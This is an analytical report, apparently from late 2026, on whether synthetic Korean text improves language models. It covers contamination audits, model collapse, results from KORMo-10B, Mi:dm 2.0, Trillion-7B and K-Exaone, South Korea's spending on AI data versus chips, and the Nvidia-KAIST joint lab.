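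Removing duplicates usually helps. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that deduplication removed 75 percent of a largely English collection of web documents. The KORMo team lost about 70 percent of its Korean corpus, mainly because public Korean datasets overlap so much, but average test scores still rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The *FineWeb2* team found that the benefit varies greatly between languages, with no clear link to how much text a language has.

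A set of synthetic questions can contain very few exact copies even without a separate cleaning step. Daekeun Kim found only one repeated question among the 303,581 in GLAN-QnA-KR. A check of 5,000 random questions found no pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.9 or more, but this is weak evidence that near-identical questions are rare in the full dataset. The chance that a sample of that size includes both questions in a given pair is about 1 in 3,700, so it would probably contain no near-identical pairs even if the full dataset had a thousand.

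### Overlap with test questions

The same measurements can detect contamination. Daekeun Kim compared 20,000 random questions from GLAN-QnA-KR with 2,500 questions from three families of Korean tests: KMMLU, HAE-RAE Bench and KoBEST (five language-understanding tasks). The highest Jaccard similarity was 0.163. Only one item, a KoBEST passage, had a cosine similarity above 0.90, at 0.901.

That cosine similarity is weaker evidence of contamination than it may seem, because with this embedding model the closest match for a typical test question scored between 0.81 and 0.84, which Daekeun Kim treats as the normal level for unrelated Korean text. Kim concludes that the dataset is "substantially contamination-free" with respect to these tests.

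The audit makes large-scale copying unlikely but is too limited to rule out smaller amounts. It samples only 6.6 percent of the dataset, so it would miss any single copied question about 14 times out of 15. It also covers only 500 of KMMLU's 35,030 questions and excludes the dataset's answers, which could also contain test material.

Jaccard similarity can also be low when a short test item is copied into a much longer question. The median question in GLAN-QnA-KR has 313 characters, or 311 three-character sequences, while some test items are a single short sentence. If a 30-character test sentence appeared word for word inside a question of median length, the two would share only 28 sequences. Their similarity would be about 0.09, which is below the audit's highest result of 0.163. The method was even less suited to one KoBEST task, for which the audit compared only a single word from each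 item. All 300 items scored 0, the only possible score for a two-character word because it contains no three-character sequences.

A better audit would search the whole dataset, including the answers, for any long passage that also appears in a test. The joint lab could do this for a million samples with little compute and publish the results with the data. It would also need to train a model on the samples in a controlled test, which Daekeun Kim did not do. GLAN-QnA-KR may be free of duplicates and test questions, but nobody has published evidence that training on it improves a model's Korean.

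## Do models improve when trained on synthetic Korean text?

Several Korean developers have trained models on synthetic Korean and published the results, which are mostly encouraging. None ran the simplest test, training two otherwise identical large models, one with the synthetic Korean and one without. There is also reason to expect harm from model collapse, a well-known problem in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy.

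### How model collapse happens

Suppose one in every 1,000 text messages in a collection contains 묵으러, the Busan dialect form of "to eat". A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 new messages. The chance that none of them contains the word is 37 percent. If none does, a second model trained only on those messages can't learn the word, and neither can a later model trained only on the second model's output. If each model trains only on 1,000 messages from the previous one, the chance that the word has disappeared rises to 53 percent after two rounds and 73 percent after five.

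Larger collections slow this loss, but real models add to it. They tend to overuse common wording, so rare words become rarer, and not only by chance. They also make mistakes, which the next model learns as if they were facts.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who named model collapse, demonstrated it under harsh conditions. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write text to replace them, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each round, but the damage was minor when they kept a tenth of the original articles in every round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that models did not collapse when trained on each round's output together with the earlier data, including the human text.

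Developers who use the joint lab's samples will almost certainly mix them with human text, so this runaway form of collapse is unlikely. But a team at KAIST found that even one round of synthetic data can be too uniform.

### KORMo-10B's synthetic Korean

The most detailed evidence on synthetic Korean comes from KORMo-10B, a model with 10.8 billion parameters. Researchers at three KAIST labs and SeoulTech, another university, trained it from scratch on English and Korean. According to *KORMo*, 68.74 percent of its Korean text is synthetic, though the token counts in the report's own list of datasets give 66.8 percent. The team generated five collections:

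| Collection | Billion tokens | Generator model | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synth-UltraFineWeb | 41.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | English prompts plus an instruction to answer in Korean |
| Synth-Nemo-HQ | 32.8 | Qwen3-30B | English prompts translated into Korean first |
| Synth-FineWeb2 | 11.0 | Qwen3-30B | New prompts applied to web pages |
| Ko-Reasoning | 7.1 | Qwen3-235B | English questions with Korean reasoning and answers |
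| Kosmopedia | 4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Korean prompts applied to the source texts of an English synthetic collection |

The team describes all five sources as English, but FineWeb2 contains no English, so the third collection probably started from Korean pages. The researchers knew that English sources could introduce the customs of English-speaking countries, and wrote prompts that asked for Korean settings. But the simplest method produced the largest collection, which makes up 43 percent of the synthetic Korean text.

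KORMo-10B's training data is less synthetic than the headline figure suggests, since Korean makes up only about 4 percent of the 3.46 trillion tokens the team assembled. Even counting the synthetic English, about two thirds of the corpus is ordinary text. The project shows that a bilingual model can get most of its Korean from generator models while learning from a huge amount of human English, but it doesn't show that a model can do without human writing.

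### Synthetic text against Korean web pages

Before training the full model, the team compared the synthetic collections with ordinary Korean web text. It trained a separate model with about 1.3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens from each source. Kosmopedia gave the best results, and most of the other synthetic collections also beat the web text.

This is the project's only direct comparison, and it is weak. The report gives the ranking but not the scores. Four billion tokens is about three per parameter, far below the usual rule of thumb of 20. In another of the team's experiments, models of this size trained on ten times as much Korean scored between 20 and 28 percent on KMMLU, a four-choice test on which guessing yields 25. The comparison may show which text helps a small model improve fastest early in training, but not which would teach a large model the most about Korea.

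Ordinary web text is also a weak baseline. When the team built a tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) partly from web pages, its vocabulary included dozens of entries from advertisements for casinos and escort services. A version built only from synthetic text had four entries that the team considered harmful.

In the tokenizer experiments, English tokenizers trained on about 60 percent synthetic text compressed even web pages well, but the team needed about 80 percent web text to get comparable compression in Korean. This suggests that synthetic Korean differs more from ordinary Korean than synthetic English does from ordinary English. The result fits Kim Hyun-woo's complaint about unnatural expressions, although compression measures word choice only indirectly.

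### A stable run and a failed one

To check whether synthetic data makes training unstable, the KORMo team trained one small model on 60 billion tokens of web text and another on 60 billion tokens of synthetic text. The synthetic-text model had no more sudden jumps in training loss than the web-text model, and its average score was slightly higher, at 45.7 against 44.5. Both models trained only on English text, so the experiment can't rule out a problem specific to Korean.

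The full model trained in two stages. Stage 1 used about a trillion tokens, nearly all of it web text. Stage 2 used 1.8 trillion tokens, about 1.7 trillion of better English text and 100 billion of Korean text, around 95 percent of it synthetic. In one attempt at Stage 2, the team used Synth-Nemo-HQ as the only synthetic Korean collection. The model's Korean scores fell to their early Stage 1 level, and its English scores swung between 55 and 63 percent. When the team used all five collections, training was stable.

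The researchers call the failure model collapse and blame the reliance on one generator and one style of prompt. Their explanation is plausible but unproven. The failed run used one round of synthetic data, while Shumailov and colleagues needed several to produce their result. The run also changed the generator, the source texts and the prompts at once. If the team kept the amount of Korean the same, the model would have gone through Synth-Nemo-HQ about three times, so repetition could have contributed. It is also odd that English suffered, since it made up well over 90 percent of the training data in that stage, so something else may have gone wrong.

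The failure still matters for the joint lab because the lab can guard against it at little extra cost by using several generator models and many kinds of prompt, as Privasis did. A developer who downloads a million samples from a single generator should mix them with other Korean data.

### What KORMo-10B learned

Nearly all of the synthetic Korean arrived in Stage 2, so the scores before and after that stage are the best available clue to its effect:

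| Test | After Stage 1 | After Stage 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KR-Clinical-QA (medicine) | 52.8 | 72.9 | 20.1 |
| Global MMLU in Korean (translated general knowledge) | 41.6 | 53.6 | 12.0 |
| KMMLU (Korean exams) | 34.5 | 44.4 | 9.9 |
| CLIcK (knowledge of Korea) | 47.8 | 51.4 | 3.6 |
| HAE-RAE Bench (Korean language and culture) | 59.3 | 62.8 | 3.5 |

The model improved most in medicine, where the facts are largely the same in every country, and least in Korean language and culture. This is expected when Korean text is based mainly on English sources, and Yi-Sang's results followed the same pattern. Part of the improvement must come from the 1.7 trillion tokens of English in Stage 2, because the English scores also rose by about five points.

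The scores below compare KORMo-10B, after further training on long documents and reasoning problems, with other base models of similar size. Base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Average of nine Korean tests | HAE-RAE Bench | KR-Clinical-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KORMo-10B | 2.9 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 77.3 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B (Kakao) | 3.2 | 60.9 | 80.8 | 65.8 |
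| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 36 | 63.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 12 | 60.4 | 74.3 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 15 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 63.5 |

This is a strong result for a university project trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. The comparison with Kanana is the most informative, because Kakao used a similar amount of training data. KORMo-10B scores more than 11 points higher than Kanana in medicine but more than 12 points lower on Korean language and culture. The KORMo team estimates that about 10 percent of Kanana's data is Korean, compared with 5.6 percent of its own, so KORMo-10B's lower score on Korean language and culture could reflect its smaller share of Korean text as well as its use of synthetic text.

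The model does better in conversation. After instruction training, it scored 8.54 out of 10 on Ko-MT-Bench, a test of Korean dialogue, the highest score among the models the team compared. But GPT-4o graded the answers, and its high marks are poor evidence that the conversation sounds natural, because GPT-4o itself turned an everyday Korean sentence into one a newsreader would say.

KORMo-10B is still weak at handling long Korean documents. When the researchers hid a piece of information in a long text, the model found it 99 percent of the time in English and 69 percent in Korean. The researchers say imbalances in the synthetic data are one possible cause.

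The KORMo report shows that this recipe can produce a good model, but not how much the synthetic Korean contributed. It doesn't compare the model with a second 10-billion-parameter model trained without the synthetic text. That second model might have scored much lower, which would show that the synthetic text helped, or it might have scored nearly as well after training on English and 48 billion tokens of ordinary Korean.

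### KT's rewritten web pages

KT used synthetic text more sparingly. According to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models*, about 14 percent of the training data for its Mi:dm 2.0 models is synthetic, and the rest comes from web pages, public collections, and licensed books and news.

KT's eight-stage filter for Korean web pages works in this order:

1. Remove documents that closely resemble others.
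2. Remove pages with too many hashtags, ellipses or odd punctuation.
3. Remove pages with abnormal perplexity.
4. Detect and repair broken characters.
5. Score each page with two classifiers, one for general quality and one for educational value.
6. Remove toxic content.
7. Delete repeated lines within a page.
8. Fix formatting, and remove or disguise personal information.

The filter rejects more than 80 percent of the Korean pages that KT collected from Common Crawl. Some of those pages have useful content in a bad layout, such as a blog post about frying pajeon surrounded by banner advertisements. KT has a language model identify the main topic of these pages, discard captions and advertisements, and rewrite the rest. The new version must then pass the same filter. The joint lab could use the same method to produce "realistic documents", because the content of a rewritten page still comes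 from a Korean person.

KT also rewrites English web pages that it didn't otherwise use. Instead of translating sentence by sentence, the model turns the content into a different type of document in Korean. In KT's example, an English page becomes a passage in the style of the speaking and writing section of the Korean university entrance exam, with questions and answers. KT usually keeps only the passage, and keeps questions only if a step-by-step check confirms the answers. The rewriting is meant to add variety, because Korean web text is mostly news, blogs and forum posts. KT doesn't rewrite text that is already synthetic, partly to stop the meaning from drifting. This is a sensible precaution against the errors that build up in model collapse.

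The finished model is strong on Korean subjects. Mi:dm 2.0 Base, with 11.5 billion parameters, scored 81.5 on HAE-RAE Bench against 68.4 for the slightly larger Qwen3-14B. Its lead on KMMLU was only 2 points overall but 16 in Korean history. Qwen3-14B scored higher in Korean-language mathematics (64.5 to 52.9) and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions in English (49.8 to 33.5). KT also reports large leads on cultural tests, but these deserve less weight because KT wrote the tests itself.

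None of these results isolates the effect of the rewriting. The closest to a before-and-after test came midway through training, when KT enlarged the model and trained it on another 100 billion tokens of carefully selected data. Its KMMLU score rose from 29.6 to 47.7 and its HAE-RAE score from 56.8 to 78.2. The data combined filtered Korean text, synthetic text and other material, any of which could explain the gains.

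At that point, Mi:dm was only about one point ahead of KORMo-10B's final base model on KMMLU, but ten points ahead on HAE-RAE Bench. The models are similar in size, and both teams gave five worked examples with each question. KT had licensed Korean books and news that the KORMo team lacked, and people had written most of KT's Korean text. The comparison suggests that synthetic text made from English is a reasonable substitute for human-written Korean text for teaching exam knowledge, but a poor one for teaching Korean language and culture. Differences in training and test software could account for some of the ten-point gap.

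### K-Exaone 2.5 and the Korean personas

The tests so far involve text that starts from web pages or English questions, while Kim Hyun-woo's approach starts from invented people. Kim has said that LG AI Research, a major Korean developer, used Nemotron-Personas-Korea for its K-Exaone 2.5 model. That is evidence of demand for the dataset, but it doesn't show that the dataset improved the model.

황 (2026) reports in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* that LG released K-Exaone 2.5 on 9 November after further training the version it had published in the summer. By LG's own measurements, a combined score from 24 tests rose by more than 70 percent in eight weeks. The individual scores that 황 gives are from tests of agents: 74.6 for office automation, 78.0 for web browsing and 59.2 for software development. These are close to the scores of recent Chinese models.

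황's account doesn't mention the personas or any test of Korean. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the technical page for the previous version, doesn't mention the personas either. LG could have used them to generate conversations with software tools, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Super, and this might have helped the agent scores. Or it could have used them only to create varied users for testing. Only a comparison with samples generated without personas would show whether they help.

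### Trillion-7B and skills carried over from English

A rival answer to the shortage of Korean data is to have a model learn most things in English and carry them over to Korean. If a model has learned from English text why warm air holds more water, it needs only enough Korean to connect the Korean words to that explanation.

The Korean startup Trillion Labs built Trillion-7B on this idea. About 85 percent of its 2 trillion training tokens are English and fewer than 180 billion are Korean, according to the *Trillion 7B Technical Report*. Training cost about $148,000 in computing time.

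When training a model, developers usually pack several short documents into one long sequence but prevent the model from using one document to predict the next. Trillion Labs' main technique is to mix languages within each sequence and let the model use earlier documents to predict later ones. For example, an English article about monsoons might come before a Korean blog post about a wet weekend, and the model could use the article to help predict the post. The documents don't have to be translations of each other.

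Trillion-7B did very well for the amount of data it was trained on, ranking third of six models of similar size on an average of tests in four languages. It scored 57.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.2 with more than eight times as much training data, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.5 with more than seven times as much.

To measure how well knowledge carries over between languages, the company asked the models the same questions in English and Korean. When Trillion-7B answered correctly in English, it was also right in Korean 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for Qwen and 67.7 percent for Llama. Trillion-7B looks much better than Qwen on another measure. When it got a Korean question wrong, it answered the English version correctly only 29.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for Qwen, so it seems to have less knowledge that it can use only in English.

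Trillion-7B has a smaller gap between English and Korean than Qwen partly because it answers fewer English questions correctly. The published percentages imply that Trillion-7B answered about 60 percent of the English questions and 54 percent of the Korean ones correctly, while Qwen answered about 73 and 62 percent. Qwen still gives more correct answers in Korean.

An experiment with images offers better support for the idea. The company taught Trillion-7B to answer questions about pictures using only English examples. On one test, it scored 66 percent in English and 61 in Korean. A similar system based on a model from the French company Mistral scored 68 in English but only 49 in Korean. The skill carried over to Korean as long as the underlying model was already good at the language.

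The report doesn't include a version of Trillion-7B trained without the new technique, so the technique's contribution is unknown. The KORMo team got slightly better results in English-only training by keeping documents separate, which makes that comparison more important. Trillion Labs' other experiments show that Korean data still matters. Adding more varied Korean text to a standard web collection raised the average KoBEST score of models with 1.8 billion parameters from 51.6 to 63.5.

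A model can transfer to Korean only what it learned from English text, which covers chemistry thoroughly but contains very little about Korean tenancy law. The questions that Trillion Labs asked in two languages were translated from an American test, so they covered the kind of knowledge that transfers most easily. If models can transfer science and mathematics from English, the joint lab has another reason to concentrate on Korean subjects.

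### Current models on Korean tests

LG AI Research released K-Exaone 2.0 on 31 July 2026 as part of the national model competition. With 750 billion parameters, it was the largest model yet developed in South Korea. LG compared it with three leading Chinese models with downloadable weights:

| Test | K-Exaone 2.0 | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional licensing exams) | 69.1 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 80.5 |
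| CLIcK (knowledge of Korea) | 84.2 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 91.6 |
| HRM8K-KSM (mathematics in Korean) | 91.1 | 91.2 | 89.4 | 94.3 |
| Ko-LongBench (long Korean texts) | 89.6 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 91.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge in English) | 83.5 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 87.5 |

All three Chinese models score higher than LG's on these tests of knowledge about Korea. LG had reason to present its model favourably, which makes the result more convincing. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3.5 has only about half as many parameters as LG's model. Among the smaller models of 2025, however, Mi:dm clearly outscored Qwen3-14B on Korean culture. The largest models now seem to learn so much from the web that a local developer's advantage disappears. LG's table is a few months old and includes no American models, so it doesn't show which model is best at Korean.

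All four models now do well at mathematics in Korean. The licensing exams are harder, and even DeepSeek gets about a fifth of the questions wrong. The gap between K-Exaone 2.0 and DeepSeek is widest on these exams, at 11.4 points, compared with 3.2 in mathematics. Hong and colleagues found in 2025 that the law sections caused otherwise strong models to fail such exams. LG doesn't break down its scores by profession, so it is unclear whether law is still the main weakness.

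LG's results also show that knowledge and behaviour respond differently to training. K-Exaone 2.0 is more than three times the size of its predecessor, but its CLIcK score rose only from 83.9 to 84.2. Its score on ROK-Fortress, a safety test, rose from 60.9 to 89.5, ahead of all three Chinese models. LG doesn't explain which data caused the increase. Developers usually teach safe behaviour in post-training, where a million samples would have much more effect than in pretraining, where a model learns most of its facts about Korea.

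Natural Korean may also be easier to teach than facts, but most of these tests can't measure how natural a model's Korean is. A model can choose the right answer about Korean customs and still address a close friend too formally. Jeong and colleagues checked models' speech levels directly and found that even Korean developers' models often mixed up everyday and formal politeness. A dataset that fixed this fault might hardly change a model's score on CLIcK or KMMLU-Pro, so the joint lab will need to test writing as well as knowledge.

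## Has South Korea spent too little on data compared with chips and models?

The 2027 budget supports Kim Hyun-woo's complaint, reported by Jie, that South Korea has neglected training data in favour of AI models and computing. In its largest new AI project, the government plans to spend almost five times as much on chips as on data. But the science ministry spent more than 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion) on training datasets between 2017 and 2024, and state auditors found some of them unusable. Much of the shortage therefore comes from spending on poor data.

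### The national foundation model project

The government announced the project in June 2025. It aims to produce a model that Korean organisations can train, modify and run without depending on a foreign AI lab, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis by Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Teams compete in a knockout contest. The ministry gives them computing power, data and recruitment money, evaluates them about every six months, and moves resources from the losers to the winners.

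Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. In the first evaluation, benchmark scores counted for 40 percent of the mark, expert review for 35 percent and user testing for 25 percent. NC AI came last and was eliminated. The ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud because its model processed images and sound with components from Alibaba's Qwen models. The rules on borrowed components were unclear until after the teams submitted their work.

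Motif Technologies, a startup founded in 2025, joined through a supplementary contest but lasted only one round. The three teams in the third stage as of October 2026 were LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. Two of them will advance. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, expects the decision by the end of 2026, while 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, reports that the evaluation will finish around February 2027.

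The contest has produced models. Stanford University's AI Index initially credited South Korea with five notable models released in 2025. The ministry asked for a recount, and Digital Today reported that the figure would rise to eight, including five from the contest. None of the three parts of the first evaluation directly measured the quality of a team's data, although the expert reviewers may have considered it. Teams therefore had a stronger reason to improve data that would raise their test scores than to produce good Korean data for others.

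### What the project spent on data

The five teams had 15 billion won in 2025 to build and process data, according to Kim at ZDNet Korea. That averages 3 billion won per team. The money paid for the datasets the ministry put on AI Hub in August 2026.

The project's full spending on data was larger. Kan and colleagues estimate that the government spent about $45 million on data in the first round, or roughly 61 billion won at the exchange rate Nam uses. Most of it went to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts, which all the teams could use. The estimate also includes about $2 million for each team to buy its own data. For five teams, that comes to about 13.5 billion won, so it is probably the same money as the 15 billion won.

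The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) put the government's combined support for the five teams at 200 billion won, including data and computing. If that figure and the $45 million cover the same period, data received about 30 percent of the money, a substantial share. The Asia Business Daily's *"Collecting Training Data for Domestic AI"... Government Seeks Public-Private Data Providers* quoted a ministry official calling high-quality data "a core element" of AI performance when the ministry was looking for data suppliers in June 2025.

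Spending on shared data then fell. For 2026 the ministry planned to spend 8.7 billion won, about a seventh of the first round's data spending, in two equal parts. The purchases include exam problems, university textbooks and lecture videos, according to *독자 AI 모델에 87억 규모 '교재' 투입…문제·전공책에 강의영상까지* (강, 2026). The teams also had a separate budget for building data in the second stage, so the total for 2026 was higher.

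People made nearly all of the shared material, and suppliers are not allowed to offer data augmented with generative models such as ChatGPT. That rule keeps out the stilted machine-written Korean that Kim criticizes. But textbooks and news articles are also written in formal Korean and contain few examples of how friends or colleagues talk, so buying more of them would do little to fill that gap.

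### The 2027 frontier AI project

On 2 October 2026 Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, described a much larger project that will run alongside the contest. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in developing a frontier model, one close to the most capable in the world. 안 reports that Ryu considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and is aiming for the level of the leading Chinese open models.

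Nam gives the expected split between chips and data. The chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which developers use to train AI models.

| Item | Amount (trillion won) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs | 3.9 | 83% |
| Training data | 0.8 | 17% |

That comes to 390 million won per GPU, a price that probably includes servers, networking and other equipment.

Data's share is small, but 800 billion won is a lot to spend on training data. It is 53 times the five teams' data budget for 2025, half of what the ministry spent on datasets from 2017 to 2024, and nearly twice the value of the whole $300 million Nvidia-KAIST collaboration. Kim spoke more than five weeks after Ryu announced the project, so the complaint makes more sense as a criticism of past spending, or of data's share, than as a claim that the state has no money for data.

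Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first considered giving the new project to the two winners of the national contest. Each winner was due to receive about 1,000 GPUs, and the project would have raised that to at least 10,000. To avoid accusations of favouritism, the ministry switched to an open call for applicants and to buying a stake instead of awarding grants. It had not decided whether to set up a special-purpose company, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

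Private investors will also have to contribute. At the same hearing, an opposition lawmaker put the project's funding at 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money. If none of the private money went to data, the 800 billion won for data would be only 5 percent of the 16 trillion won total.

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, puts the government's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, had reported almost the same figure, 9.43 trillion, in October. So Parliament seems not to have cut the total by much, though it could still have changed the split between chips and data. According to 이, the ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to decide around February 2027 where to invest.

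### Who is buying 260,000 GPUs

The best-known evidence of South Korea's spending on computing is a plan for more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs, which NVIDIA (2025) announced on 31 October 2025. Companies are buying about four fifths of them:

| Buyer | GPUs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Government, with Korean cloud companies | Over 50,000 | Computing for researchers, startups and AI companies |
| Samsung Electronics | Over 50,000 | Semiconductor manufacturing, robots |
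| SK Group | Over 50,000 | Semiconductors, industrial cloud services |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Factories, self-driving cars |
| Naver Cloud | Over 60,000 | AI for businesses, robots and machines |

The public chips will arrive over several years, starting with 13,000.

Most of this equipment has little to do with the Korean language. Simulating a chip factory or training a self-driving car doesn't require better Korean dialogue data, so comparing all 260,000 GPUs with the supply of Korean text exaggerates the imbalance. Naver's GPUs and the public ones, about 110,000 in total, are the most relevant, but they will also do other work.

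Public budgets also leave out what companies spend on data. KT, for example, licensed Korean books and news for its Mi:dm models. This spending helps the companies that can afford it, but the licences usually prevent them from sharing the text. Kim's claim is strongest for university labs and startups, which have to rely on public data.

### The 908 public datasets

South Korea began paying for training data long before the national contest. The state's Board of Audit and Inspection published its findings on these programmes on 12 August 2026. The science ministry had spent the 1.6 trillion won on 908 datasets, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026). That is an average of about 1.8 billion won per dataset. The annual average was about 200 billion won, as much as The Korea Times reported for the five teams' entire support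 package.

The auditors blamed weak coordination between government bodies for overlapping projects. For example, the Personal Information Protection Commission paid for a dataset of 1,000 images of people's mouths, all of which resembled part of a dataset the science ministry already had. Duplication on this scale wastes little money, but it suggests that nobody compared the plans in advance.

Errors inside the datasets are more serious. Some public datasets were difficult or impossible to train on because of mistakes in the annotations (the labels people add to data) or in the matching of files. Suppose a speech dataset pairs each recording with a transcript, but the files are off by one. A recording of a customer ordering pajeon would be paired with the next customer's order for cold noodles, and a model trained on the pair would learn to write the wrong words. One such mistake can ruin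 thousands of correct recordings and transcripts. Software can fix it if every file is off by the same amount, but only after someone notices the error.

MLex doesn't say how many of the 908 datasets had such faults, so the audit isn't enough to estimate how much money was wasted, but it supports Kim's point that checking data takes more effort than producing it. The auditors told the ministry to coordinate projects before work begins and to set common quality standards. They told the National Information Society Agency, the public body that runs AI Hub, to maintain datasets better after completion.

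### Too little money, or the wrong data?

Timing explains part of the mismatch. The programmes began in 2017, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. For much of that period, developers wanted labelled examples for one task at a time, such as photographs of teeth marked healthy or decayed, and the ministry paid for those. A general-purpose language model needs varied text in very large amounts, and even an excellent dataset of the earlier kind can teach it almost nothing about Korean.

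Researchers' later work is good evidence that the earlier spending left a gap. In 2025 the KORMo team still had to generate most of its Korean text, and Son and colleagues collected questions for Yi-Sang but couldn't republish all of them. Neither team would have needed to do this extra work if the 908 datasets had included a large, varied collection of Korean text that anyone could use and share.

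More money for data would not necessarily close the gap either. The five teams' 15 billion won produced at least the 1.56 trillion tokens on AI Hub, or about 100 tokens per won. At that rate, 800 billion won would produce more than 80 trillion tokens, four times the corpus that Upstage used for Solar Open. The total would be much lower if the money went on licensed books and broadcasts, but tokens in bulk are affordable. But the supply of natural Korean text is limited by how much people have written, and the Korean part of FineWeb2 holds at most about 62 billion tokens.

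This limit matters more as developers get more chips. With ten times as many GPUs, a developer can train the same model on roughly ten times as much text in the same time. The supply of Korean text doesn't grow with the number of chips, so the developer has to make up the difference with English, synthetic text or repeated Korean. In that sense, Kim is right that spending on computing has outpaced spending on data.

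Careful checking costs little by comparison. If a reader costs an employer 60 million won a year (an assumed figure), the eight years of work needed to read a million samples would cost 480 million won, a little more than the cost of one of the frontier project's 10,000 GPUs. Even if the joint lab had people read 10 million drafts to find a million good ones, it would pay about 4.8 billion won, or the cost of 12 GPUs. Specialists in law or medicine would cost more and read more slowly, but the total would still be small compared with the budget for chips.

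Nam describes the 800 billion won as money to buy data. If the ministry reserved 5 percent of it (40 billion won) for checking, it could pay people to read about 83 million samples at the same assumed wage.

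## What does Nvidia gain, and who will be allowed to use the data?

Nvidia can profit from a good Korean dataset even if nothing in the files favours its products, because most developers who train on it will probably use Nvidia chips. Critics fear that free models and data will gradually make Korean developers more dependent on Nvidia's hardware and software. Text files are a poor way to do that, but the joint lab's computing, tools and jobs create stronger ties.

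### The July 2026 agreement

The $300 million collaboration covers an initial five years. NVIDIA expects to contribute $50 million worth of computing a year, or $250 million of the total. That would leave $10 million a year for everything else, including the ten or more KAIST researchers the lab plans to fund each year.

The researchers will work on Nvidia equipment at its Korean "cloud partners", companies that rent out computing power. Nvidia says Naver is one of these partners, and SK Telecom is due to become another, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA deepens Korea AI factory partnerships during Jensen Huang's visit*. The July announcement doesn't name the lab's suppliers. If Nvidia pays them for the computing time, the money will go to companies that buy its chips.

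Computing worth $50 million a year is a lot for a university group. Kan and colleagues estimate that the startup Motif Technologies needed about $15 million worth to train its Motif 3 model, including experiments, so one year's contribution could cover three such projects. The joint lab doesn't plan to build a foundation model, so it should have plenty of computing for generating and testing data.

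Nvidia also plans to hire Korean researchers full-time. It has begun recruiting in South Korea and expects to make its first hires by the end of 2026, EconoTimes reports. The July announcement also mentions joint appointments but gives no details. The head of KAIST's AI graduate school told 김 that the aim was to let top researchers do world-class work in South Korea. Nvidia jobs in Seoul would help with that, but they could also draw people away from Korean universities and companies.

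Jie describes the lab as Asia's first joint AI research lab between Nvidia and a university. NVIDIA calls it the first joint AI lab between a Korean university and any global technology company, but KAIST (2024) announced an AI research centre with Naver and the American chipmaker Intel in April 2024. Nvidia's claim holds only if a centre with three partners doesn't count.

### Why a chip company gives data away

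Economists call two products complements if people use them together. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other usually rises. Kan and colleagues argue that AI models and applications are complements to Nvidia's chips, and compare Nvidia's strategy with Google's decision to give away the Chrome browser. Chrome made the web easier to use, and Google earns money from web advertising.

The same reasoning applies to training data. In an invented example, a hospital in Busan has 500 million won to build an assistant that answers patients' questions in natural Korean. Preparing the training data would cost 300 million won and computing 400 million, so the hospital drops the plan. If someone publishes suitable data for free, the hospital can go ahead and spend 400 million won on computing. Another chipmaker could win the business, but Nvidia dominates the market and can expect to get most such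 orders.

Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president for applied research at Nvidia, said in a lecture at Seoul National University in April 2026, "Whenever good things happen in AI, it is an opportunity for Nvidia to grow" (Digital Today, 2026).

Kan and colleagues think national AI projects are especially useful to Nvidia. They expect the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to use a growing share of the world's new computing capacity, which would leave Nvidia dependent on a few very large customers. Most of those customers are also developing their own chips. A country that trains its own models gives Nvidia another buyer. This is the analysts' explanation, but it fits Nvidia's behaviour in South Korea well.

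Nvidia says on its NVIDIA Nemotron research site that it runs the Nemotron project to help it design better AI systems and to support open AI development. The first reason directly benefits its business. NVIDIA's *Open Secret* credits work on Nemotron with the discovery of NVFP4, a way of storing numbers that uses four bits per parameter during training. Using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up calculation, so a discovery made while training a free model can improve the chips that Nvidia sells.

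### Naver and Nemotron 3 Ultra

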